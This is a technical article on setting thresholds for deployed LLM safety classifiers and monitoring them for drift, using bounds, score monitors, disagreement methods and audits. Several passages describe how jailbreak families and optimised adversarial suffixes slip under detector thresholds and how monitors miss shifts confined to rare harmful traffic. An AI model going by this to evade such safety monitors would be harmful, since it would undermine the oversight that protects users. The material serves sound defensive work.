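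These calculations assume independent examples. A thousand conversations from ten heavy users, or from one template, contain much less information than a thousand from different users.

Setting the threshold at the sample quantile gives a false-positive rate that is right on average, so the true rate exceeds the budget about half the time, even with a large sample. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each to target a 5% false-positive rate. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%.

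They propose a stricter rule for operators who must stay within budget. If the threshold is the score at rank k, the probability that the true rate exceeds α is at most

v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is below a tolerance δ. With 9,900 examples, α = 1% and δ = 5%, this leaves 82 scores above the threshold instead of 99. In the worked example, the detection rate would fall from 95.3% to about 94.6%, or seven more missed cases a day.

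The rule also sets a minimum sample size, n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), which is 299 for these values. With exactly 299 examples, the threshold must be the highest score. *SwarmReconGuard* used the third-highest, which leaves a 42% chance that the true rate is above 1%.

### A bound that covers every threshold

The figure of 9,900 applies to one threshold. An operator who sets several, or who wants to choose after looking at the scores, needs the estimate to be accurate at all of them at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound gives such a guarantee. Let F(t) be the true share of harmless scores at or below t, and F̂(t) the share in the sample. Then

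P(supₜ |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where supₜ picks out the largest gap at any t. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, recounts its history: the three statisticians proved a bound of this form in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990.

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and ε to 0.002 gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.002²), or about 461,000 examples, 47 times as many as before. Most of the increase comes from using the same margin at every threshold, which requires enough examples for the threshold where the standard error is largest. That threshold is the median score, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, compared with 0.0099 at a 1% rate, so the sample size grows by a factor of 25. The remaining factor of nearly two comes from covering all thresholds at once, with a guarantee instead of an approximation.

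*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) applies the bound to a detector that learns only from safe inputs. If the operator sets the threshold for a target false-alarm rate q using scores from m separate harmless inputs, the true rate is at most q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) with probability 1 − δ. For 9,900 scores and δ = 5%, the added term is 1.4 percentage points, so with a 1% target, the true rate is below 2.4% with 95% probability.

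Newer bounds have a smaller margin in the tails. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove one whose margin shrinks with the square root of the share of scores beyond t, but they leave its constants unspecified. Reeve's version has explicit constants and can cover just part of the curve. When it covers only thresholds that at most 1.2% of harmless scores exceed, it needs about 17,000 examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.2 percentage points above the measured one. Most operators can collect that many, so the 461,000 examples required by the classic bound are a poor reason to give up on a guarantee.

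### Tests on separate data

The false-positive rate on the sample used to set the threshold matches the target by construction, so testing the threshold requires separate data. Berlin calibrated a fraud detector on 59,706 legitimate payments and tested it on 139,315 others from the same dataset. The 1% threshold flagged 1.023% of them, and the 0.1% threshold flagged 0.1005%. The 0.01% threshold flagged 0.0093%, but that was only 13 payments, with a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016%.

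A random split like this tests only for sampling error, because both parts come from the same traffic. A test of whether a threshold transfers should use separate data from a later week, another product or another group of users. *Gate AI* describes a simple version of this test, which is to recompute the threshold for each data source alone and see how widely the results vary.

The operator should count the errors at the exact threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) re-examined a public filter whose software estimated its error rates by interpolating between neighbouring thresholds. For one of its 21 configurations, the software reported a false-positive rate of 50%. Direct counting gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

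Xiao also tested whether the filter's threshold transfers to new tasks. To catch malicious instructions that pass from one AI agent to the next, the filter flags any reply that closely resembles the records the agent retrieved. Xiao set the threshold on 192 harmless replies so that at most three would raise an alert, and none did. On 192 replies to new harmless tasks, the same procedure gave 15 alerts (7.8%) when GPT-6 Luna wrote the replies and 69 (35.9%) when GPT-6.1 Sol did.

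The new tasks were of the same four kinds as the old ones, including quotation and the reuse of templates, but the wording of the requests and the format of the records had changed. Each set of 192 came from only 24 request templates, so the 7.8% could partly be chance, but the 35.9% is too large for chance to explain. The stricter threshold did not reliably keep the false-positive rate down, and it caught only one of 19 replies that passed on a working instruction, compared with 11 at the filter's default setting.

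If none of n independent harmless examples raises an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Anthropic reported zero false positives for a classifier it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to find conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes how hard it is to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

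Anthropic's staff generated test prompts from a list of risk indicators that the agency supplied. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts, all synthetic to protect users' privacy. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, and produced no false positives. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so roughly 80 were harmless if the total was about 300. Zero false positives on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 4%.

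Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that it performed well on real traffic but gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differed from those on synthetic data.

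### Detection close to the threshold

Raising a threshold that is too low reduces false alarms, but it can also show how much of the earlier detection depended on the low threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false-positive rate on separate prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate over twelve families of attack also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on the chat model Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

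For some attack families, the gaps are much larger than the averages. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of one attack family, although its AUC for that family was 0.918. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a chat model, at least one family had an AUC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. With a budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

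On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same family at the recalibrated threshold, with false alarms on 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, it caught the whole family, with false alarms on 7.6%, or 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts. If both groups' scores had followed bell curves with the same AUC of 0.942, the same increase in false alarms would have raised detection only from about 73% to 79%.

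Such a steep rise means that nearly all of the family's scores lie in a narrow band just below the threshold. The prompts were variations on a single request, which helps explain why they scored alike. When the team applied the same kind of attack to 850 different requests, MTK still caught only 11.2%.

When a family of harmful conversations scores in a narrow band just above the threshold, a slight drift can cause the classifier to miss most of them. On a bell curve, the thresholds for 5.4% and 7.6% false positives are 0.17 standard deviations apart. If the harmful scores in the worked example fell by that much, the detection rate would drop from 95.3% to 93.4%. For a family in such a narrow band, the same fall could cut detection from 100% to about 11% without changing the false positive rate. If that family made up 50 of the 1,000 harmful conversations a day, missed cases would rise from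 47 to 91.

Sampling error can have the same effect before any drift occurs. At a 5% rate, two standard errors on 500 prompts is about two percentage points, nearly the whole gap between the rate at which the detector catches a ninth of the family and the rate at which it catches all of it. Two careful teams could calibrate the same detector on different samples and reach opposite conclusions about this attack. A single detection rate is therefore a weak baseline, and the operator should measure each family's detection rate separately at the chosen threshold and at thresholds slightly above and below it.

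The detector's stored examples matter as much as its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with ones resembling the missed family and recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On a third model, Mistral, both detection rates fell. Detection of the family on Mistral also ranged from 0% to 100% depending only on which examples were randomly drawn.

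The attackers in these experiments used published methods and did not adapt to the detectors, so detection rates would probably be lower against attackers who did. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate what a particular product's users would send.

### The baseline record

A threshold applies to one version of a classifier. Berlin recalibrates at every model release and converts the raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 means 0.1%. Programs that use the scores can then keep their settings when the model changes. The conversion holds only while harmless traffic resembles the calibration sample, and checking that requires the original scores. For tests that compare live scores with the baseline, and for any later decision to reset the threshold, the operator needs a record containing:

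- **The classifier:** its exact version, the version of any model whose internal signals it uses, and its stored examples and random seed. If a language model does the classifying, the record also needs its prompt and the score the program assigns when no verdict arrives.
- **The input settings:** length limits, the rule for cutting long inputs, formatting, and the unit that receives a score.
- **The policy:** the definition of harmful content in force at the time, and the instructions given to the people who labelled examples.
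- **The threshold:** its value to full precision, the budget behind it, the treatment of ties, and the response that an alarm triggers.
- **The reference sample:** the raw scores and, where privacy rules allow, the inputs, with their dates, sources and method of selection. If the operator cannot keep the text, then length, language, product and type of user are the minimum for detecting a changed population.
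- **The false-positive rate on separate data:** the counts as well as the percentage, so that others can compute the sampling error, with separate figures for long inputs and for the main groups of users.
- **The detection rate for each attack family:** measured at the threshold and on either side of it, along with the harmful test inputs and their scores.
- **The headroom:** in the worked example, the 95th percentile of harmless scores is 1.645, so the headroom is 2.326 − 1.645 = 0.68.
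- **The normal alarm count:** the daily number of alarms over several weeks, including how much it varies between weekdays and weekends.

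## Watching the scores when no labels are available

Once the classifier is in service, the operator in the worked example receives about a million scores a day and almost no labels, so daily monitoring has to rely on the inputs, the scores and the reference sample.

Score monitoring cannot reveal concept drift, such as when a topic is newly banned, because the scores stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this on lending data. When the test changed only the labels, which recorded who had defaulted, every monitoring metric stayed at its baseline value in every time window. When the inputs had also changed, flipping 2–20% of the labels had no further effect on the metrics.

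The lack of an alarm from label-free monitors is generally weak evidence that a classifier is healthy. Simulated drift in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) cut a classifier's precision from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

### Signals near the threshold

The simplest signal is the alarm rate, the share of all inputs that the classifier flags. If π is the base rate of harmful inputs,

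alarm rate = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × detection rate.

In the worked example, the alarm rate is 1.09%. Because most alarms are false, this rate mainly measures false alarms. The measure is precise because, if conversations are independent, the daily count of 10,953 alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 105.

High percentiles of the scores respond to the same drift with less noise, because more scores lie near them. The most useful percentile depends on the operator's limit for the false-positive rate. For a 2% limit it is the 98th, because the rate passes 2% when the 98th percentile of harmless scores passes the threshold, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The operator should therefore track the headroom at the 98th percentile, which is 2.326 − 2.054 = 0.27, as well as the 0.68 at the 95th.

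The difference matters when only part of the traffic changes. Suppose a new group of users makes up 1% of harmless conversations, and all of their conversations score above the threshold. The false-positive rate doubles to 2%, but the 95th percentile rises only from 1.645 to 1.75. Headroom measured at the 95th percentile would still be 0.58, which looks safe.

Live percentiles also include the harmful conversations, since the operator cannot remove them without labels. If attacks doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, the 98th percentile of all scores would rise by about 0.02 even if the scores of harmless conversations stayed the same.

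Another signal is the share of scores in a narrow band just below the threshold. A band of width d holds exactly the conversations that would set off new alarms if every score rose by d. In the example, a rise of 0.1 would add about 3,000 alarms a day, because that many conversations score less than 0.1 below the threshold. The operator can count these conversations from the live scores without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

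The band is less useful for spotting attacks that have slipped under the threshold. If a family of 50 harmful conversations a day moved from just above the threshold to just below it, the count in the band would rise by 50, less than the change of about 55 expected from chance alone. All these signals also need finely graded scores, so they are of little use for a guard model that gives nearly every input a score of zero or one.

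### Escalations in a two-stage filter

A two-stage filter has a second, lower threshold that an operator can monitor. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's cascade, in which a probe applies this threshold and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

The shares given earlier, 5.5% escalated and 0.05% refused, come from a trial on production traffic in December 2025. They amount to 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals per million exchanges. Chance variation is about 0.4% of the escalation count and 4.5% of the refusal count, so a small relative change shows up much sooner in the escalations.

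Suppose the classifier in the worked example escalated conversations that score above 1.6, which about 5.5% of harmless ones do. A rise of 0.02 in harmless scores would add about 2,200 escalations a day, over nine times the chance variation in that count. The same rise would add only about 530 alarms, five times the chance variation in the alarm count.

Comparing the two stages also helps with diagnosis. If escalations rise but final flags do not, the likely cause is new harmless traffic that the probe scores too high. If both rise, attacks may have increased, but this is hard to confirm in Anthropic's system. The final score for an escalated exchange gives the probe a weight of 55% and the larger classifier 45%, so drift in the probe also shifts the final score.

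The share of traffic that a cascade escalates can be compared only within one version of the system. An earlier cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested escalated about 10% of traffic and a later one escalated 5.5%, but they used different first stages, so the drop is not drift. Operators have a financial reason to watch this share, because the larger classifier accounts for nearly all the cost of a cascade that begins with a probe. But an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second stage, so it leaves the share unchanged.

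### An early warning

Headroom allows a simple forecast. Let τ be the threshold, L the limit on the false-positive rate, q the current 1 − L percentile of harmless scores, and r the weekly rise in that percentile. The time left is

weeks to limit = (τ − q) / r.

If harmless scores rise by 0.02 standard deviations a week, the false-positive rate would climb from 1% to the 2% limit in (2.326 − 2.054) / 0.02, or about 13.6 weeks. It would be 1.23% after four weeks and 1.52% after eight.

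The operator should extrapolate the headroom rather than the false-positive rate, because under a steady drift the headroom shrinks linearly while the false-positive rate rises faster and faster. A straight line drawn through the false-positive rates at the start and after four weeks would reach 2% in week 17, more than three weeks after the actual rate does.

The forecast depends on several assumptions:

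- **The drift continues at the same pace.** A product launch, a model update or a new group of users can use up the remaining headroom in a day.
- **The operator has measured the pace accurately.** At 0.015 a week the limit is 18 weeks away, and at 0.025 it is 11. With a million independent scores a day, the standard error of the 98th percentile is about 0.003. With a daily sample of 10,000 it is 0.03, more than a week's drift, so the trend would take several weeks to measure.
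- **The movement comes from harmless scores.** A steady growth in attacks also raises the live percentiles.
- **The classifier and its threshold stay the same.** After an update, the operator needs a new reference sample before the forecast means anything.
- **The curve keeps its shape,** if the operator tracks the average score or the 95th percentile instead of the 98th. If the curve of harmless scores widened by 13% without moving, the false-positive rate would reach 2% and the average score would not change at all.

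Even when these assumptions hold, the forecast covers only false alarms. The detection rate could be falling over the same 13 weeks.

### Distances between whole distributions

The signals above each follow one part of the score curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares the entire curve with the reference sample. Let F̂_ref(t) be the share of reference scores at or below t, and F̂_live(t) the same share for recent scores. Then

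D = supₜ |F̂_live(t) − F̂_ref(t)|,

the largest gap between the two shares at any score. D is 0 for identical samples and 1 for samples that do not overlap.

Two samples from the same source also differ slightly by chance. In a single comparison of such samples, with sizes n and m, the distance has a 5% chance of exceeding about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). With a million scores in each sample, this threshold is 0.0019, but repeated tests need a higher threshold.

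When the whole bell curve moves by a small amount δ, D is about 0.4δ. The weekly drift of 0.02 would therefore push D past 0.0019 in less than two days, about 13 weeks before the false-positive rate reaches its limit. At that limit, D is about 0.11. In large samples, the KS test can clearly detect a drift long before it is large enough to matter.

With small samples, the KS test can instead miss important changes. In the earlier case of a new group whose conversations all score above the threshold, D is 0.0099. With 10,000 scores in each sample, chance alone can produce a D of 0.019, so the test would probably miss this change. Yet the alarm count would double from about 100 to about 200 per 10,000 conversations, an increase clearly too large to be chance. The KS distance is a useful check on the shape of the curve, but it does not replace the signals near the threshold.

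Inputs can also change without moving the scores, for example when users start writing in another language that the classifier scores in the same way. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change by comparing the inputs' embeddings. For m reference embeddings x and n live embeddings y, the usual estimate of its square is

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

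The kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) measures the similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ controls how quickly it falls. The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples. If both samples come from the same source, the result is close to zero.

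Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect many changes in the inputs that don't appear in the scores, but most changes in what people write about don't affect a classifier's errors. MMD also requires computing a similarity for every pair of inputs, so operators usually apply it to small samples.

### The rare-class blind spot

The live scores are a mixture of two curves. If F₀ describes harmless scores and F₁ harmful ones, the curve for all traffic is

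F = (1 − π)F₀ + πF₁.

The operator sees any change in F₁ multiplied by π, which is about 0.001 in the worked example. The table shows the effect on each signal under the two shifts examined earlier.

| | No drift | Harmless scores up 0.5 | Harmful scores down 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases a day (unknown to the operator) | 47 | 47 | 250 |
| Alarm rate | 1.09% | 3.48% | 1.07% |
| Headroom at the 95th percentile of live scores | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
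| Scores less than 0.1 below the threshold | 0.30% | 0.82% | 0.30% |
| Scores above an escalation threshold of 1.6 | 5.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| KS distance from the reference | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| Scores above 4, per day | 532 | 733 | 191 |

When the harmless curve moves by 0.5, the largest gap is 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 0.20. When the harmful curve moves by 1, the gap within that class is 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.38, but multiplying by π reduces it to 0.0004, a fifth of the smallest gap that two samples of a million can detect.

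A change confined to the harmful class cannot produce a KS distance greater than π. Even if every harmful conversation began to score like a harmless one, the distance would reach only 0.00095, and the test would still miss the change. The problem is worse for MMD because its squared distance scales with π², which reduces it by a factor of a million.

More data does not solve this. Samples of about 23 million scores each could detect a distance of 0.0004, but a rise of 0.001 in the scores of harmless inputs produces the same distance. Scores on ordinary traffic shift by more than that for benign reasons.

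The last row of the table is an exception. Few harmless conversations score above 4, so most of the conversations counted there are harmful, and the count falls by 64%. An operator whose classifier separates the classes this well should watch the count in that region. A drop is ambiguous, though, because the count would fall just as far if two-thirds of the attackers gave up. The count also would not change if attackers kept their old methods and added a new one that scores low from the start.

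### A test on four safety classifiers

Jun Wen Leong's *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measured how well the KS distance works on four real classifiers. The two small ones were a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa and a moderation model called Text-Moderation. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, have 8 and 9 billion parameters.

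Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from one of five sources:

- harmful prompts that another model had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, a mixed language of Singapore
- long texts that combined harmless and harmful passages
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier

The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest KS distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. The experiment had 800 runs, including 20 random repetitions of the design.

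A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired stream without a shift triggered no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came after 39.7 new prompts on average.

The monitor raised an alarm at some point in all 800 shifted streams. Each of the 106 failures under these conditions involved false alarms before the shift, in the paired stream, or both.

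The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect through DeBERTa's scores and 86 through ShieldGemma's, while the optimised suffixes took 37 through DeBERTa's and 28 through ShieldGemma's. An operator can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

These shifts were far more abrupt than most real drift. The traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point, so the monitor was partly detecting the arrival of harmful prompts. Leong states that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in the scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy.

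Two details of the experiment show that score alarms can be a poor guide to whether prompts are harmful. The software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long prompts, but the monitor still raised alarms on streams of these long prompts. In a separate test, Leong streamed 22 prompts whose suffixes had caused DeBERTa to misclassify them as safe. With the suffix intact, they scored about 0.01, like ordinary safe prompts, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

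Dilution also weakened the monitor. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected the shift 80% of the time only when at least 20% of traffic came from the shifted source. The harmful share in the worked example is much smaller, at 0.1%.

Leong also tested the monitor on harmless traffic from five kinds of source, including code, creative writing and long conversations. With the alarm level set from a single dataset, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on the mixed traffic. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the false alarms, even though Leong had already removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe. This test used only DeBERTa, but the reference sample has to resemble real traffic here too, as it does for the classifier's own threshold.

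The set of reference scores also has to be large enough. When 30% of a stream came from shifted prompts, a monitor with 100 reference scores detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams, and one with 500 detected it in all 10.

In a smaller test, MMD on the embeddings detected the shift in all 120 streams, each time at the first full window of 100 shifted prompts. Because the result was the same for every classifier and every shift, it could not be used to judge how serious a shift was. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10%, based on only 30 windows per classifier.

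### Estimating whether each verdict is right

A monitor could track accuracy more closely by estimating how likely each of the classifier's verdicts is to be wrong. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes to estimate this from a safety classifier's internal activations. They used separate probes for passed and blocked inputs because the only possible error is missing harm in the first case and blocking something harmless in the second. The probes need labelled examples for training but not for the monitoring afterwards.

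The classifier's own scores are little help in finding the harmful items it missed, because it gave many of them confidently safe scores. Across the researchers' comparisons, probes that used the activations caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of the missed items than probes that used only the score.

To test the new monitor, Sandoval and Topcu mixed items from ten categories of harm, one category at a time, into traffic that Llama Guard 3 was screening. They had trained the probes without that category. They ran each category ten times, slowly raising the share of injected items from zero to 30%. The new monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. A KS monitor on the scores also raised an alarm in all 100, at a median share of 13.4%. On clean traffic, the new monitor gave 14 false alarms in 90 streams and the KS monitor gave none, so the new monitor's earlier detection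 may be due as much to a more sensitive setting as to a better signal.

In the median run, neither monitor detected the change until the new category exceeded a tenth of all traffic. In the worked example, that would be over 100,000 conversations a day.

Updating the reference sample can keep later harmful categories from setting off an alarm. In a further test, the researchers responded to some alarms by retraining the probes and adding the new category to the reference, then injected another category. In two of five sequences, a later category never set off an alarm, because the reference already contained so much harmful material that the monitored counts did not rise. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether the undetected category had done any damage.

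### Disagreement among models

Operators also want a monitor that doesn't raise an alarm when inputs change harmlessly. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called D3M. It relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. These models give the same prediction, even for an input that looks new, when the training data is enough to determine the answer. Otherwise their predictions differ, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

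D3M gives the model a probabilistic last layer, which can generate many alternative predictions for each input without retraining. The monitor then works as follows:

1. Draw m inputs from healthy data that played no part in training, and record the model's normal prediction ȳᵢ for each.
2. Generate K alternative sets of predictions (5,000 in the experiments). For each set, calculate the share that differ from the normal ones, and keep the largest share, φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ], where 1[·] counts 1 for a difference and 0 otherwise.
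3. Repeat this 1,000 times to find the normal range of φ.
4. In service, calculate φ for m new inputs and raise a health alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the healthy values, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate.

The team tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from new hospitals, a newly collected version of a standard photograph dataset, and tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. The table gives the share of tests in which D3M raised an alarm, for different numbers of new inputs.

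| | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, did about as well as D3M, with 82%, 83% and 96% at 50 inputs. It needs the original training data and further training during monitoring, while D3M needs neither.

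Individual runs varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 heart disease records. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on healthy data was below 10%, and repeated the procedure until they had ten such runs. An operator can make the same check before deployment, but should expect some calibrations to fail it.

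The best evidence that D3M rarely raises alarms over harmless shifts comes from records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The researchers trained a model on older records to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to successive half-years from 2018. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer alerts than the other methods. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed patients over 85 into the test data. Performance dropped clearly, and every method detected the change. On this one dataset, D3M's advantage was therefore that it raised fewer unnecessary alarms.

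The paper also proves guarantees for an idealised version that searches every model that fits the training data well, rather than a sample of them. The proofs assume that there are two classes and that the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same, which excludes concept drift. Given enough training data, the false-alarm rate stays close to α if none of these models disagrees more with the deployed model on new inputs than on old ones. Given enough inputs, detection is reliable if the largest disagreement is higher on new inputs than on old ones. If disagreement rises for some models but the largest value does not, the detection rate stays around α no matter how many inputs the operator collects. A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely.

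The step from disagreement to lost accuracy is weaker. A fall in accuracy implies that some well-fitting model disagrees more. The paper's converse result requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's original error rate and κ limits how much the shift can change the probability of any set of inputs. But that limit also applies to the set of inputs on which two models disagree, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. No shift can meet the condition, so only the experiments support the claim that an alarm indicates lost accuracy.

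D3M can also miss drift that affects a rare class, because φ is a share of all inputs. In the worked example, fewer than one in five batches of 200 conversations would contain any harmful ones.

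## Measuring missed cases with labels and planted tests

Missed cases are barely visible in unlabelled traffic, so an operator needs conversations that people have read and classified to measure the detection rate. Staff who review alarms already produce such labels, but only for flagged conversations. These labels give the number of harmful conversations caught, C, and the number of false alarms, F, which is enough to calculate precision, C / (C + F). They give no information about the number of missed cases, M, which the operator also needs to calculate the detection rate, C / (C + M).

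In the worked example, precision drops from 8.7% to 7.0% when detection falls to 75%. It would drop by the same amount if the classifier stayed healthy but harmful conversations fell from 1,000 a day to 787. Either way, reviewers would see 10,750 flags, 750 of them on harmful conversations.

### Random audits of unflagged items

The direct way to estimate M is to draw unflagged conversations at random and have people read them. With a healthy classifier, the day's 990,047 unflagged conversations include 47 missed cases, so an audit of 3,000 finds 3,000 × 47 / 990,047 = 0.14 missed cases on average. After detection falls to 75%, the average is 0.76. The audit finds no missed cases 87% of the time when the classifier is healthy and 47% of the time after the fall, so finding none doesn't show whether detection has fallen.

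Finding one missed case does not help much either. Each audited conversation represents 330 unflagged ones, so finding one missed case gives an estimate of 330 missed cases a day. With 953 cases caught, the estimated detection rate would be 74%, even if the true rate were still 95.3%.

A random audit would need about 36,000 conversations to tell the two situations apart reliably. If five or more missed cases counted as a sign of trouble, the audit would catch the fall 95% of the time and give a false warning 3% of the time. Reading the conversations at one minute each would take 600 hours.

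Labelling mistakes also matter more in a large audit. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they will report 36 missed cases that do not exist, compared with fewer than two real ones when the classifier is healthy. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone counts it.

### Audits weighted toward the threshold

Missed cases are spread unevenly over the scores. In the example, 39 of the 47 score between 1.6 and the threshold of 2.326, a band that holds only 4.5% of unflagged conversations. An auditor can find more missed cases by reading more conversations from that band, but then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

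Let pᵢ be the probability that the audit selects unflagged conversation i, and let yᵢ be 1 if reviewers find it harmful and 0 otherwise. If S is the set of audited conversations, the estimated number of missed cases is

M̂ = Σᵢ∈S yᵢ / pᵢ.

A missed case that had a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20, because on average 19 others like it went unread. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is right on average as long as every unflagged conversation has some chance of selection. If the auditor never reads conversations with low scores, the estimate leaves out every missed case among them.

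If the audit selects conversations independently, the standard error is √(Σ yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ), where the sum runs over all unflagged conversations. The same correction works for flagged items when staff review only some of them. The estimated detection rate is Ĉ / (Ĉ + M̂), where Ĉ is the estimated number of catches.

The table compares three ways to spend 3,000 labels.

| | Missed cases found, healthy | Found after the fall | Standard error of M̂, healthy (true value 47) | Standard error after the fall (true value 250) |
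|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.14 | 0.76 | 124 | 287 |
| Half in the band | 1.3 | 5.8 | 79 | 236 |
| Four-fifths in the band | 2.1 | 9.1 | 117 | 361 |

With four-fifths of the labels in the band, finding five or more missed cases would again be a useful warning sign. This would happen in 95% of audits after the fall and 6% of audits of a healthy classifier, and each audit would need a twelfth as many labels as a random audit.

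But weighting the audit heavily toward the band gives a poor estimate of the total number of missed cases. Each missed case found below the band then counts as about 1,575, so a single one dominates the estimate. Splitting the audit evenly between the band and the rest gives a better estimate, though its standard error is still larger than the number of missed cases in a healthy day. An operator who needs the detection rate, not just a warning, has to pool audits over weeks or months.

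The gain from a weighted audit also depends on how the missed cases score. If attackers find wordings that score like ordinary conversations, most of the new misses lie far below the threshold, and the weighted audit finds no more of them than a random audit would.

### Timing the audits

Operators can also choose when to request labels. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) presents a policy of the same name that requests expert labels more often when the inputs look unusual, but never lets more than a set interval pass without one. The paper compares it with a fixed schedule and with a policy that requests labels only when a drift detector that uses no labels raises an alarm. The eight data streams in the comparison included a real email inbox with spam and a face recognition task in which more and more people wore masks.

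MLDEMON gave the best trade-off between the number of labels used and the error in estimated accuracy. The policy that collected labels only after an alarm usually beat the fixed schedule but sometimes did much worse. Ginart and colleagues also prove that this alarm-based policy has no useful worst-case guarantee with any detector, because accuracy can fall while the inputs look the same. Some audits should therefore take place even when no score monitor has raised an alarm.

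Their policy tracks overall accuracy, which is the wrong target for a rare class. In the worked example, accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points when detection drops from 95.3% to 75%. An operator could still use the policy's schedule for audits weighted toward the threshold.

### Planted tests

Audits are expensive because reviewers read thousands of harmless conversations to find one missed case. Operators can avoid this search with planted tests, which are inputs with known correct answers that they send through the live classifier.

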